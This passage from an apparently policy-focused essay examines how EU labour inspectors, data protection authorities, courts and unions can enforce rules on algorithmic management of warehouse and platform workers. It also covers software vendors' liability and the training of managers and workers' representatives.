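**Labour inspectors**, by contrast, can see that the belt keeps stopping and that people skip their breaks, but may not know how to examine the program that drives them. Inspectorates can still put considerable financial pressure on platforms when they work with other authorities. In Spain, after the Supreme Court ruled that Glovo's riders were employees, authorities sought about €450 million in contributions and fines from the delivery company.

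The European Parliament's employment committee tried to combine the two kinds of expertise. Its 2025 draft report would have made labour inspectorates responsible for checking both health and safety and whether employers' algorithms discriminate, according to Baker McKenzie's *European Union specific regulation of technological impact on the workforce ahead*. The Platform Work Directive instead leaves data protection matters to the data protection authorities, allows fines up to the GDPR's maximum and requires these authorities to cooperate with labour authorities. Cooperation is probably more realistic in the short term because few inspectorates employ data specialists, but it works only if one authority can use what the other finds. For example, an inspector who notices a cluster of back injuries should be able to ask the data protection authority to obtain the pickers' targets.

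**Courts** can give the worker back what she has lost, but only if someone brings a case. Unions did so in Bologna, where a court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's booking system discriminated against riders. The system gave riders worse access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. It had the same kind of flaw as the picker's program, because it recorded absences without the reasons for them. Because the unions could sue in their own name, no individual rider had to prove how many shifts they had lost through the ranking. Courts can sometimes also intervene in how a company is run. Earlier this year, a court in Milan placed the Italian arms of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation.

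Unions often learn of a problem first because their members work with the system every day. Unless they can strike, they depend on others to impose sanctions, and many workplaces have no union. The leaked proposal on reviews is therefore attractive, since it would let the people who notice a pattern start a formal procedure.

A fine's deterrent effect depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a law required the warehouse to check its 15,000 warnings a year, and each check took a manager 40 minutes at €30 an hour. The checks would cost €300,000 a year. If the fine for skipping them were €20 million, the warehouse would save money by complying as long as the chance of being fined was above 1.5 per cent a year. With a fine of €2.5 million, the chance would have to exceed 12 per cent. Few authorities by themselves could inspect enough employers to reach that level. Representatives with access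 to the data could raise the chance at little public cost by telling an authority where to inspect.

### Faults in a vendor's software

Suppose the picker loses her job because the program counts stoppages as working time. She can bring her claim against the employer whether the vendor falsely promised that the program could read the conveyor's records or the warehouse decided not to pay for the connection.

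Vendor liability matters to her if the employer is insolvent, and it matters more to a job applicant whom the same flawed software rejects at one company after another. But European law offers few claims against a vendor for lost work:

- Under the GDPR, a vendor that only processes data for an employer is liable if it breaks the duties that apply to processors or departs from the employer's lawful instructions. A bad formula that the employer accepted may be neither.
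- The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not for a lost job alone. A picker whom an excessive pace injures might have a claim against the vendor, if she can prove that a defect in the program caused the injury.
- A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault and obtain evidence in other cases, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

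American law may offer applicants more. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a company whose software many employers use to screen candidates. In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that the vendor had acted as the employers' agent. The decision means a vendor cannot always avoid a discrimination claim by pointing out that it is not the employer, though the court did not find that the software discriminated.

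Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an employer also takes on a developer's duties if it changes the purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the warehouse bought a tool to predict how many staff it needs and then used it to choose whom to dismiss, the warehouse would become responsible for the technical documentation and testing. This seems fair, because the vendor could not have tested the tool for a use it did not know about.

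In other cases, the employer is best placed to make the vendor pay, because it chose the product and negotiated the contract. It can insist on access to logs, help explaining decisions, and a promise to correct faults within a set time. A small firm that buys a standard subscription has little power to negotiate these terms, so lawmakers could make them compulsory for software that evaluates workers. The vendor would then have to help with a review even if its contract didn't mention one.

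### Training for managers and representatives

A manager who decides on warnings needs to know which events the program cannot record, where else those events are recorded, and how to reject a score. The warehouse could teach this by giving managers 20 past warnings, letting them decide which to uphold, and then showing them the maintenance records. A half-day session for 20 managers would take 80 working hours, or €2,400 at €30 an hour. Unlike a lecture on bias, it would also show which managers had upheld every warning.

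Workers' representatives need different skills, because they look for patterns. If they hear that the night shift received 60 of last month's 100 warnings, they should ask how many people work at night, how many items they handled and which belts they used. They also need to know what they can legally demand from the employer and which authority to contact if it refuses. In Germany, works council members can attend training needed for their council work, with pay and at the employer's expense. The ETUC wants stronger training rights for representatives throughout the EU, and in January 2026 the European Parliament called for every worker to have a right to training during working hours.
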